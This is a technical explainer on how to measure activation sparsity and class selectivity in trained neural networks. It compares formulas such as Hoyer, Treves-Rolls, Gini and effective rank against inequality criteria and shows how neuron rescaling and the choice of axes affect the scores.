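# Measuring sparsity and selectivity in trained neural networks

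## What sparsity and selectivity mean in a neural network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. In a sparse trained network, most neurons have values at or near zero on any one input. A selective neuron responds much more strongly to one kind of input, such as pictures of dogs, than to everything else. Measuring either property takes little computation, since it only involves running some inputs through the network, recording the neurons' values, and counting or averaging them.

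Measures of sparsity and selectivity might help a researcher judge how well a network has learned. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, trained small networks on lists of 40 signs, each +1 or −1, where the right answer is the product of the first three signs and the other 37 are irrelevant. A network can get its training examples right by memorising accidental patterns across all 40 positions, which may take many neurons, but a network that has found the rule should need only a few. A small set of active neurons might therefore be a sign of real learning. It might also be a sign of several other things, and to tell them apart, a researcher first needs to define exactly what to count.

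### Neurons, layers and activation functions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the layers between the network's input and output are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

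Whether "silent" has an exact meaning depends on the activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so researchers can find silent neurons by counting zeros. Many newer networks use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU. SiLU multiplies the sum $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives about 2.86 at $z=3$, about −0.14 at $z=-3$ and about −0.0005 at $z=-10$. These negative outputs are small but not zero, so a researcher has to either pick a cutoff below which an activation counts as silent or change the network. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) swapped GELU for ReLU in an image model so that they could count zeros. Accuracy on a 21,000-class image dataset fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

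Language models add a further complication. Their neurons sit in so-called feed-forward layers, and in most current models these layers are gated. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, write such a layer as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_d\big((W_u x)\odot \sigma(W_g x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, each $W$ is a matrix of weights, $\sigma$ is usually SiLU or GELU, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each neuron thus computes *two* weighted sums of the same input. One goes through $\sigma$ and becomes the gate, the gate multiplies the other sum, and $W_d$ carries the products onward. A gate near zero all but switches the neuron off. But the product can also be tiny when the gate is wide open, if the other sum happens to be small.

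A gated neuron's "activation" could mean at least three things: the gate, the ungated sum, or their product. The product is the natural choice because the rest of the network receives it. None of the three is reliably zero. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of model designs, says that gates encourage selective use of neurons without enforcing strict sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues get round this problem by measuring critical sparsity, the highest share of activations that one can set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its performance. This number is useful, but it measures the share of activations the model can do without rather than the share that are zero.

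### Test accuracy and the generalisation gap

Researchers train a network on one set of data (the training set) and test it on data not used in training (the test set) to find out whether it has learned anything beyond its examples. Test accuracy is the share of test examples the network gets right. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

High test accuracy is different from a small gap between training and test accuracy, though people sometimes treat them as the same achievement. Suppose one network scores 99% in training and 90% on the test, while a second scores 60% on both. A measure that tracks only the gap would rank the second network first because it has no gap, even though it is much worse.

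Test accuracy and the gap between training and test accuracy move together in *grokking*, which Leon studies. In grokking, a network reaches near-perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy stays poor, and test accuracy climbs only much later. Because training accuracy stays near 100%, any rise in test accuracy shrinks the gap by the same amount. This relationship can easily fail, as in Leon's other task, where the inputs come from four clusters, two per class. Leon flips about 5% of the training labels at random and leaves the test labels clean. A network that learned the true rule and ignored the flipped labels would score about 95% in training and 100% on the test, a gap of minus 5 points. If it also memorised the flipped labels, its test accuracy would still be 100%, but its gap would be zero.

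### The table of activations

Running $N$ inputs through a layer of $n$ neurons gives a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron. The entry $H_{iu}$ is the activation of neuron $u$ on input $i$. Nearly every measure of activation sparsity or selectivity is a summary of this table.

What counts as a row or a neuron depends on the network. For an image classifier, a row is an image. For a language model, it is usually one token, which is a word or piece of a word. Li and colleagues ran 800 text examples of 512 tokens each through the language model T5, which makes 409,600 rows. In a convolutional network, which slides one small set of weights across the whole picture, we treat a whole feature map, which is a grid of values, as one neuron. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, average that grid to get a single entry.

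Population sparseness measures how few neurons respond to a given input. Lifetime sparseness measures how few inputs in a set a given neuron responds to. Activation sparsity is the share of all activations, across every neuron and input, that are zero or negligible, regardless of which neurons or inputs they belong to.

Class selectivity is also computed down a column, but it requires a label for each row, which the table does not contain. Suppose a neuron has activations 1, 0, 1, 0 on four pictures. Relabeling the pictures doesn't change these activations, so the neuron is still silent on half of them and its lifetime sparseness stays the same. Its selectivity, however, depends on the labels. If the first two pictures are cats and the last two are dogs, its mean activation is 0.5 for each class and it has no selectivity. If the first and third are cats and the other two are dogs, it is a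 perfect cat detector.

Grouping inputs by cluster or by class can change a neuron's score. For the four-cluster task, Leon scores neurons on how far they specialise in one of the four clusters, not in one of the two classes. A neuron that is equally active on both clusters of a single class, and silent otherwise, gets 0.5. Grouping the same rows by class would give it a score of 1.

Terminology varies between fields. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008), an encyclopedia article on the brain, uses "selectivity" for what others call lifetime sparseness, which doesn't involve class labels. For on/off neurons, it defines "sparseness" as the fraction that are active, so a lower number means a sparser code. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* applies one formula both to each cell across odours and to each odour across cells, and high values mean sparse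 responses.

### Two tables with the same sparsity

Here are four neurons and four inputs, each input from a different class. In this table, which has its ones on the diagonal, every neuron responds to a different input:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

And here neuron A is always on, while B, C and D are dead, meaning zero on every input tested:

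| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ship | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the sixteen entries in each table are zero, so both have an activation sparsity of 75%. Population sparseness is also the same, because each input (row) activates one of the four neurons. The columns differ. In the diagonal table, every neuron is silent on 75% of inputs, while in the always-on table, neuron A is active on every input and the others are always silent. The class selectivity index, which compares a neuron's mean activation for its preferred class with its mean for the rest, is 1 for every neuron in the diagonal table and 0 for every neuron in the always-on table. The diagonal network can therefore use this layer to distinguish cats from ships, but the always-on network can't use it to distinguish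 any of the inputs.

Averaging lifetime sparseness over the neurons does not distinguish the diagonal table from the always-on table. The average must be 75% in both, because adding up the zeros column by column gives the same total as adding them up row by row. Foldiak and Endres note that average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness always agree for neurons that are simply on or off. The two averages can differ when activations are graded and the formula is nonlinear. Leon's lifetime sparsity is an average of this kind. It is calculated the same way as Leon's activation sparsity, and the two can differ only because Leon computes one on training and test inputs together and the other on training inputs alone. One has to look at the neurons individually to tell the two tables apart. Even then, a dead neuron gets the highest possible lifetime sparseness, just above a neuron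 that responds to one rare and important thing, so it makes sense to report the share of dead neurons separately, as Leon does.

Training can also be designed to rule out the always-on table. *Sparse Filtering*, by Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, proposed a training method that seeks both population sparseness and high dispersal, which means that every neuron should have roughly the same mean squared activation. That mean is 0.25 for every neuron in the diagonal table, but in the always-on table it is 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other three. If most entries are zero and the neurons have similar mean squared activations, the zeros must be spread fairly evenly over the columns, which produces lifetime sparseness.

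After finding that only about 3% of the entries were nonzero in T5-Base, Li and colleagues checked whether trained networks ever look like the always-on table. In the first layer they examined, a few neurons were active on around half of the 409,600 tokens, but about 93.5% were active on fewer than one in ten, and none was dead. The least active neuron responded to about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four. It would very likely have looked dead on a sample a hundredth the size, so whether a neuron counts as dead depends on the inputs tested.

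Brains can come closer to the degenerate case. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that only a small fraction of neurons in the rat auditory cortex responded vigorously to any tone. Half of the cells did not respond to any of the sounds, and many of the rest responded briefly or weakly to a broad range of frequencies, so narrow tuning did not cause the sparsity.

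### Sparse weights

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero or negligible. One can compute it from the stored weights alone, without running the network on any inputs. It implies little about how often a neuron is active. A neuron may respond to every input or to almost none, whether it has one nonzero weight or thousands.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set weight sparsity and activation sparsity separately. In their sparsest language models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, while they allowed 1 activation in 4 to be nonzero wherever they controlled activation sparsity. But sparser weights also led to sparser values in the running sum that connects the layers. They also warn that weight-sparse models are often confused with mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of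 their parts. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its weights unused on a given input, but nearly all of them are nonzero, so it is dense by this definition.

### From neuroscience to language models

These ideas are older than modern networks. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain by recording from one cell at a time to find what makes it fire. In 1972 Horace Barlow argued that sensory systems represent the world with as few active neurons as possible. Foldiak and Endres credit the terms "population sparseness" and "lifetime sparseness" to a 2001 paper by Willmore and Tolhurst, who showed that a code can have one without the other.

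The neuroscience also gives a reason to doubt that more selectivity is better. Foldiak and Endres call a code with a separate neuron for each item, like the diagonal table, a *local* code. It is easy to decode, but $N$ on/off neurons can represent only $N$ items, compared with $2^N$ if every combination is used (4 compared with 16 in the small tables above). Worse, the items share no neurons, so what the system learns about one item does not carry over to similar ones. Dense codes may generalise well but are hard to decode. Foldiak and Endres favour sparse codes, in which a modest number of neurons respond to each item, as a compromise. If they are right, there is no reason to expect test accuracy to rise steadily with sparsity or selectivity.

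Engineers took up sparsity for a more practical reason, to avoid wasting computation on multiplying by zero. Gated layers yield few exact zeros, so current methods predict which neurons will end up near zero and skip those. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made language models generate text up to 1.99 times as fast by skipping 70% of the computation in these layers. This is a result about efficiency, and the number of neurons a model can do without doesn't show how well it has learned its task.

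Interpretability researchers study how a network computes its answers. They want units that a person can understand, and a neuron that responds to one recognisable thing is an obvious candidate. Their basic tool is *ablation*, which means fixing a neuron's activation at a constant, usually zero, to see what the network loses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ablation to study how the language model Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Keeping about 200 neurons and ablating all the others preserved the behaviour almost perfectly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to groups of neurons behind many recurring behaviours. "Sparse" has another meaning here: a particular behaviour depends on few neurons, though many others may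 be active at the same time.

Ablation tests whether the network uses a neuron, which neither sparsity nor selectivity measures. Leavitt and Morcos point out that if several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them may change little even though the information is vital. The result also depends on the value the neuron is set to. Setting a neuron to zero can put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so Arora and colleagues mainly set neurons to their average activation instead. The always-on neuron A has a constant activation of 1, so setting it to its average changes nothing, while setting it to zero silences the entire layer.

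## Sparsity formulas and the properties they satisfy

Suppose a layer of four neurons has activations (8, 1, 1, 0) on one input and (4, 4, 0, 0) on another. Counting zeros makes (4, 4, 0, 0) the sparser of the two, because it has two inactive neurons and (8, 1, 1, 0) has one. Most other formulas measure how unevenly the activation is spread across the neurons, and they rank (8, 1, 1, 0) as sparser because a single neuron has 80% of the total.

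Each formula takes a list of $n$ activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and ignores their signs. The list can be a row of the table of activations, which gives population sparseness, or a column, which gives lifetime sparseness. It can also be a set of weights. The formulas often use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares.

### Counting silent neurons

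The share of zeros is the number of entries with $h_j = 0$, divided by $n$. It doesn't depend on the size of the nonzero entries, so replacing the 8 in (8, 1, 1, 0) with 8,000 or 0.0001 leaves it unchanged. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object that this makes the measure useless for noisy data, where hardly any entries are exactly zero.

The usual fix is to count entries at or below a small cutoff $\varepsilon$, but then the result depends on $\varepsilon$. With a cutoff of 0.01, the shares are still 25% for (8, 1, 1, 0) and 50% for (4, 4, 0, 0). With a cutoff of 1, they are 75% and 50%, so the first vector now ranks as sparser. Leon treats a neuron as active above $10^{-4}$ in the task with 40 signs and above $10^{-7}$ in the four-cluster task, a thousandfold difference. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*,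 Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) simulated networks that learn to represent natural images and pointed out that a higher threshold gives a higher sparseness value for the same network.

### Ratios of norms

Dividing the L1 norm by the L2 norm gives 1 if only one neuron is active and $\sqrt{n}$ if all of them are equally active. Squaring favours large entries, so concentrating a fixed total in fewer neurons raises the L2 norm while the L1 norm stays put. The ratio is $10/\sqrt{66} \approx 1.23$ for (8, 1, 1, 0) and $8/\sqrt{32} \approx 1.41$ for (4, 4, 0, 0), and lower means sparser. The Hoyer measure turns this ratio round and stretches it to run from 0 to 1:

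$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

Neuroscientists mostly use a formula that they credit to Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls:

$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_j h_j/n\right)^2}{\sum_j h_j^2/n}.$$

Here too, a low value means a sparse list. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* lists its attractions, among them that it works for both on/off and graded neurons and assumes nothing about how the firing rates are distributed. The numerator is $L_1^2/n^2$ and the denominator is $L_2^2/n$, so

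$$a = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(1-\sqrt{a})}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

For lists of the same length, Hoyer always falls as $a$ rises. The two formulas therefore rank such lists identically.

The smallest possible $a$ is $1/n$, not 0. A version by Vinje and Gallant corrects for this and makes high values mean sparse, as *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* sets out:

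$$S = \frac{1-a}{1-1/n}.$$

Some researchers leave out the denominator. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* omits it when measuring units in deep image networks on 2,000 photographs.

Hoyer and $a$ rank single lists of the same length identically, but their averages over several lists can rank layers differently. Suppose two equally wide layers are each measured on two inputs, and one has $a = 0.10$ and $a = 0.50$ while the other has $a = 0.28$ both times. The steady layer is sparser by average $a$ (0.28 against 0.30). But Hoyer decreases linearly with $\sqrt{a}$, which averages 0.53 for the steady layer and 0.51 for the variable one, so the variable layer is sparser by average Hoyer.

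### Gini, top-k energy and entropy

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the activations from smallest to largest, so that $h_{(1)}\le\dots\le h_{(n)}$, and compute

$$\mathrm{Gini}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i}(2i-n-1)\,h_{(i)}}{n\sum_i h_{(i)}}.$$

Each activation is weighted only by its rank, with negative weights for small activations and positive weights for large ones. The index is 0 when all activations are equal and $1-1/n$ when only one neuron is active.

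Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, study language models with two further formulas, both built on squared activations, or "energy". Top-k energy is the share of total energy in the largest k% of entries. Effective rank starts by turning the energies into proportions, $p_j = h_j^2/\sum_i h_i^2$. Their entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, is 0 if one entry has all the energy and $\ln n$ if every entry has the same amount. Effective rank is $e^H/n$, roughly the share of neurons that carry the energy. (A variant that applies a softmax before taking the entropy comes up with the correlational evidence.)

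| Formula | Sparser means | (8, 1, 1, 0) | (4, 4, 0, 0) | Sparser list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | higher | 25% | 50% | (4, 4, 0, 0) |
| Share at or below 1 | higher | 75% | 50% | (8, 1, 1, 0) |
| L1/L2 | lower | 1.23 | 1.41 | (8, 1, 1, 0) |
| Hoyer | higher | 0.77 | 0.59 | (8, 1, 1, 0) |
| Treves-Rolls | lower | 0.38 | 0.50 | (8, 1, 1, 0) |
| Vinje-Gallant | higher | 0.83 | 0.67 | (8, 1, 1, 0) |
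| Gini | higher | 0.60 | 0.50 | (8, 1, 1, 0) |
| Top-25% energy | higher | 0.97 | 0.50 | (8, 1, 1, 0) |
| Top-50% energy | higher | 0.98 | 1.00 | (4, 4, 0, 0) |
| Effective rank | lower | 0.29 | 0.50 | (8, 1, 1, 0) |

Whether top-k energy gives (4, 4, 0, 0) the maximum score depends on k. It does at k = 50%, because two of the four neurons hold all the energy.

When all active neurons have the same activation, several of these formulas only measure the share of neurons that are active. If that share is $s$, Treves-Rolls and effective rank both equal $s$, and Gini equals $1-s$, the share of zeros. The formulas give different information from this count, and from one another, only when activations vary among the active neurons.

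Checking a published number against its formula can also reveal an inconsistency. For prompts that open with an unrelated random word, Jin and colleagues report that the top 10% of entries hold 82% of the energy on average, with an effective rank of 0.60. But a list with 82% of its energy in a tenth of its entries can't have an effective rank above about 0.24, and averaging over prompts raises that limit only to about 0.3. My best guess is that the reported value uses a different normalisation, such as entropy divided by $\ln n$.

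### Six criteria

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria. Four of them go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality in 1920, which explains the names. With activation in place of wealth, they are:

- *Robin Hood*: moving some activation from a stronger neuron to a weaker one lowers sparsity, as long as the weaker one doesn't overtake it.
- *Scaling*: multiplying every activation by the same positive number leaves sparsity unchanged.
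- *Rising Tide*: adding the same positive amount to every activation lowers sparsity, unless the activations were all equal to begin with.
- *Cloning*: joining the list to an exact copy of itself leaves sparsity unchanged.
- *Bill Gates*: once a neuron is strong enough, making it stronger still raises sparsity.
- *Babies*: adding a silent neuron raises sparsity.

Only the Gini index satisfies all six properties. The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning. It gives (4, 4, 0, 0) a score of 0.59 but the doubled list (4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) a score of 0.45. The count of zeros fails Robin Hood, because moving 1 from the largest value to a smaller one, which turns (0, 1, 3, 5) into (0, 2, 3, 4), should lower sparsity but leaves the count at one. It also fails Rising Tide, Bill Gates and Cloning, though it would pass Cloning if Hurley and Rickard had used the fraction of zeros instead of the number.

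Gini has since got company. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, prove that their PQ Index, a ratio of two norms with a correction for length, also meets all six criteria. With the L1 and L2 norms, it is

$$1 - \frac{L_1}{\sqrt{n}\,L_2} = 1-\sqrt{a}.$$

The Treves-Rolls formula also satisfies all six properties, once it is reversed so that higher values mean greater sparsity. The Vinje-Gallant rescaling violates Cloning, because duplicating the list (4, 4, 0, 0) lowers its score from 0.67 to 0.57. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) proves that $1-\sqrt{a}$ never exceeds the Gini index. For the two example lists, $1-\sqrt{a}$ is 0.38 and 0.29, while the Gini index is 0.60 and 0.50.

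Even the Gini index needs to be defined, because its normalisation varies between papers. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) normalises it by $n+1$ instead of $n$. This version fails Cloning, since (4, 4, 0, 0) scores 0.40 but (4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.44.

Hurley and Rickard's original table of results also has a mistake. It lists L2/L1 as failing Rising Tide and Hoyer as passing. These results can't both be true for vectors with a fixed number of entries, because Hoyer rises whenever L2/L1 does. In their own test case, adding 0.5 to each entry of (1, 3, 5) lowers L2/L1 from 0.657 to 0.637, so L2/L1 passes. Pastor and colleagues later corrected some of the other proofs.

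Top-k energy and effective rank were not among the fifteen, and both fail the Robin Hood property. Moving one unit from the 3 to the 1 in (10, 3, 1) gives (10, 2, 2). The activations are now more even, so sparsity should fall. But the squares of the two weaker neurons now add up to 8 instead of 10, so the top neuron's share of the energy rises from 0.91 to 0.93, and effective rank drops from 0.47 to 0.46. Both changes indicate greater sparsity, so evening out the weak neurons can move either measure in the wrong direction. Effective rank does satisfy the property if the transfer is made in squared activation instead of activation.

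### Do the criteria suit networks?

Dalton was thinking about incomes, and some of these criteria look odd when the population is a layer of neurons.

The most troublesome property is Babies, which requires that adding zeros increase measured sparsity. Adding four dead neurons to a layer with activations (8, 1, 1, 0) doesn't change what the network computes, but it raises the Hoyer measure from 0.77 to 0.87, the Gini index from 0.60 to 0.80, and the share of zeros from 25% to 62.5%. By these measures, a training method that only kills neurons would look like one that produces a sparse code.

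Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also satisfy Babies, so one can't drop Babies and keep the other three. The proof starts with $n+1$ copies of a list of $n$ activations, which together are as sparse as the original list by Cloning. Emptying one copy and distributing its contents among the others in proportion to their existing values is Robin Hood in reverse, so sparsity rises. This leaves $n$ slightly enlarged copies of the list plus $n$ zeros, or one zero per copy. By Scaling and Cloning, that is exactly as sparse as the original list with one silent neuron added. The practical solution is to remove dead neurons before computing sparsity.

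Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "arguable". It is useful for comparing layers of different widths. Duplicating every neuron in a layer and halving the outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, and a measure that satisfies Cloning gives both versions the same score. But such a measure doesn't show the absolute number of active neurons, which may be what matters. Pastor and colleagues distinguish sparsity, a relative measure, from entropy, an absolute one. The lists (1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) are equally sparse, though the first has one active neuron and the second has two. Effective rank gives this absolute number if it is not divided by $n$.

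Rising Tide requires the sparsity score to fall when every activation in a layer goes up by 1, even though no information has been gained or lost. The next layer can cancel the change by adjusting its biases.

The Bill Gates property concerns how a sparsity measure responds to one very large value. In a layer of 1,000 neurons where 999 have activation 1 and one has activation 1,000, no neuron is silent, but the Hoyer score is 0.97. A layer of the same size with 400 neurons at activation 1 and 600 silent neurons has a Hoyer score of only 0.38. Hoyer and Gini agreed on the two small lists at the start, but here Gini reverses the order, with 0.50 for the layer with the outlier and 0.60 for the one with 600 silent neurons.

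### Rescaling a neuron without changing the network

Scaling is too narrow a criterion for networks, although it seems the safest one. It covers only multiplying every activation by the same number, while a ReLU network allows a separate multiplier for each neuron.

Take a neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$. Its contribution to the next layer is $v\max(0, w\cdot x + b)$. For any $c>0$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0,z)$, and so

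$$\frac{v}{c}\,\max(0,\; c\,w\cdot x + c\,b) = v\,\max(0,\; w\cdot x+b).$$

Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ scales its activation by $c$ but does not change the network's output on any input. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) extends this from a single neuron to networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections.

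Rescaling the first neuron of (4, 4, 0, 0) by $c = 10$ gives (40, 4, 0, 0). Hoyer rises from 0.59 to 0.91, Gini from 0.50 to 0.70 and top-25% energy from 0.50 to 0.99, while effective rank falls from 0.50 to 0.26. Using $c = 0.001$ instead gives (0.004, 4, 0, 0), which raises the share of silent neurons from 50% to 75% at a cutoff of 0.01. Neither rescaling changes what the network does. Only the share of exact zeros stays the same, because multiplying by a nonzero $c$ neither creates nor removes zeros.

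Rescaling a neuron multiplies its whole column in the table of activations by the same $c$. Hoyer, Gini and Treves-Rolls satisfy the Scaling criterion, so their values don't change when computed down a column. They can change when computed along a row, which compares different neurons. A measure with a fixed cutoff can change in both cases.

Rescaling a neuron can change the measured sparsity of weights as well as activations. It multiplies a row of one weight matrix by $c$ and divides a column of the next by $c$, which can change the Hoyer and Gini scores of either matrix and the number of weights under a cutoff, though exact zeros stay zero. Gonon and colleagues avoid the problem by using the product of the weights along each path from input to output. Every path through the rescaled neuron includes one factor of $c$ and one of $1/c$, which cancel.

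Rescaling neurons can change which ones variance-based pruning keeps, because the method removes the neurons whose activations vary least. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) rescaled the neurons of a ReLU network by factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared the sets of neurons the method would keep in functionally identical copies. The overlap (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) was 0.35, close to the roughly one third expected from random selection. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared L2 norm of its outgoing weights cancels the scaling factor $c$, and that score selected the same neurons every time.

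Rescaling by a factor of 100 is an extreme test, and ordinary training may not produce anything so lopsided. In principle, weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, removes the freedom to rescale. Scaling a neuron's incoming weights $w$ by $c$ and its outgoing weights $v$ by $1/c$ makes its penalty proportional to $c^2\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2/c^2$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the L2 norm. This is smallest when the scaled incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this the neural balance theorem. It applies to a network that has reached the optimum of the penalised problem, and gives no guarantee for one that stopped early or trained without weight decay. But a researcher can impose the balance after training, or multiply each activation by the norm of its outgoing weights before computing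 a score. I haven't seen a good reason not to do one or the other when comparing ReLU networks.

Gated layers can also be rescaled without changing the function they compute. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that one can multiply the weights of the ungated sum (the one that the gate multiplies) by $c$ and divide the outgoing weights by $c$. This multiplies the neuron's output before the outgoing weights by $c$. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that SiLU, unlike ReLU, doesn't satisfy $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$, so rescaling the gate's own weights does change the function. The size of a gate is therefore meaningful, but the size of the product is arbitrary until someone fixes the scale. Counting exact zeros instead doesn't help, because gated layers have hardly any.

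### The choice of axes

So far, each entry in the list has represented a neuron. Researchers also apply these formulas to hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer of a language model to the next, but it is less clear what an entry in a hidden state represents.

Neurons have natural axes because the activation function acts on each one separately. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that one can reorder the neurons in a gated layer, along with their weights, without changing the layer's function, but rotating them into mixtures of each other generally changes it. The hidden state that enters the layer, however, is only multiplied by matrices, so one can rotate it and build the opposite rotation into the matrices that read it. If the normalisation steps between layers treat all coordinates alike, the whole model can compute the same function with a rotated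 hidden state.

Sparsity scores change when a vector is rotated. Rotating (4, 4, 0, 0) by 45 degrees in its first two coordinates gives (5.66, 0, 0, 0), and another rotation gives (2.83, 2.83, 2.83, 2.83). All three vectors have the same length, but their Hoyer scores are 0.59, 1 and 0. Pastor and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining sparsity relative to a chosen set of axes.

This affects Jin and colleagues, who measure the last hidden state. Their comparisons between inputs to the same model use the same axes, so the differences they find are real along those axes. Comparing the level of sparsity in two models is much less reliable, because each model has its own axes. Jin and colleagues also report the mean absolute activation, taking lower values to mean sparser. Halving every coordinate halves this mean without concentrating the activation in fewer coordinates, so they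 compare it only within one model and layer.

A score for a hidden state also needs a baseline. *Creative destruction*, a simulation of activity in mammal brain networks, gives the Treves-Rolls value of a standard normal distribution as 0.64. A long list of random values from that distribution, with no structure and almost no zeros, therefore has a Hoyer score of about 0.20. Its Gini index is about 0.41 and its effective rank about 0.48, so a Gini index of 0.4 in a hidden state is not evidence of sparsity.

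### Width and averaging

Hoyer fails Cloning, so its value depends on the width of the layer. If half the neurons are silent and the rest are equally active, Hoyer is 0.59 for 4 neurons, 0.39 for 16 and 0.30 for 1,024. It levels off at 0.29 as width increases, so the effect of width is trivial when comparing two wide layers but large in a toy network. Gini is 0.50 at every width.

Sparsity can also be averaged across layers in more than one valid way. Suppose one layer has 100 neurons and 90% zeros, and another has 900 neurons and 50% zeros. Averaging the two percentages gives 70% and weights the layers equally, while averaging over all 1,000 neurons gives 54%, the share of zeros in the whole network.

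For formulas other than simple counts, pooling activations from several inputs into one list can create sparsity that no single input shows. If four neurons all have activation 1 on one input and all have activation 9 on another, each input's activations have a Gini index of 0. The pooled list has an index of 0.40, only because one input produced stronger responses. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) computes Gini on pooled activations, so its scores mix unevenness among neurons with differences in overall response strength between inputs.

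Hoyer scores also depend on whether they are averaged over inputs or over neurons. Leon computes Hoyer for each input and averages over inputs, then computes it for each neuron and averages over neurons. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two averages can correlate surprisingly poorly. The always-on table from earlier illustrates how they can differ. Every row has a single active neuron, so the average over inputs is 1. When Hoyer is computed for each neuron, A scores 0, and the dead neurons B, C and D have no score because the formula divides zero by zero.

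The mathematics doesn't determine how to score dead neurons. Diao and colleagues observe that an all-zero list is sparse if one counts important entries and dense if one looks at how evenly the energy is spread. The always-on table averages 0.75 over neurons if the three dead neurons are scored as 1, and 0 if they are scored as 0 or left out.

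## Class selectivity measures compared on the same neurons

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, scored thousands of neurons with several selectivity measures, and the measures often disagreed. One neuron in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, looks like a nearly perfect detector of Monarch butterflies when judged by the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 of which show Monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the image set don't activate it at all.

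The measures use different parts of a neuron's column in the activation table. Some compare averages, some use only the largest entries, and some find the threshold that best separates one class from the rest.

### What each measure asks

The class selectivity index (SI) compares averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience for networks with ReLU neurons:

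$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean on all the other classes. SI is 0 if all classes have the same mean and 1 if only one class activates the neuron. Near 1, a small increase in SI means a large increase in the ratio of the two means, which is 3 at an SI of 0.5, 19 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.98. Rescaling a neuron's activations doesn't change its SI, because the factor cancels. A dead neuron gives zero divided by zero, which Morcos and colleagues score as 0.

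*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different score, which is closer to precision and is based on the labels of the images that activate a neuron most.

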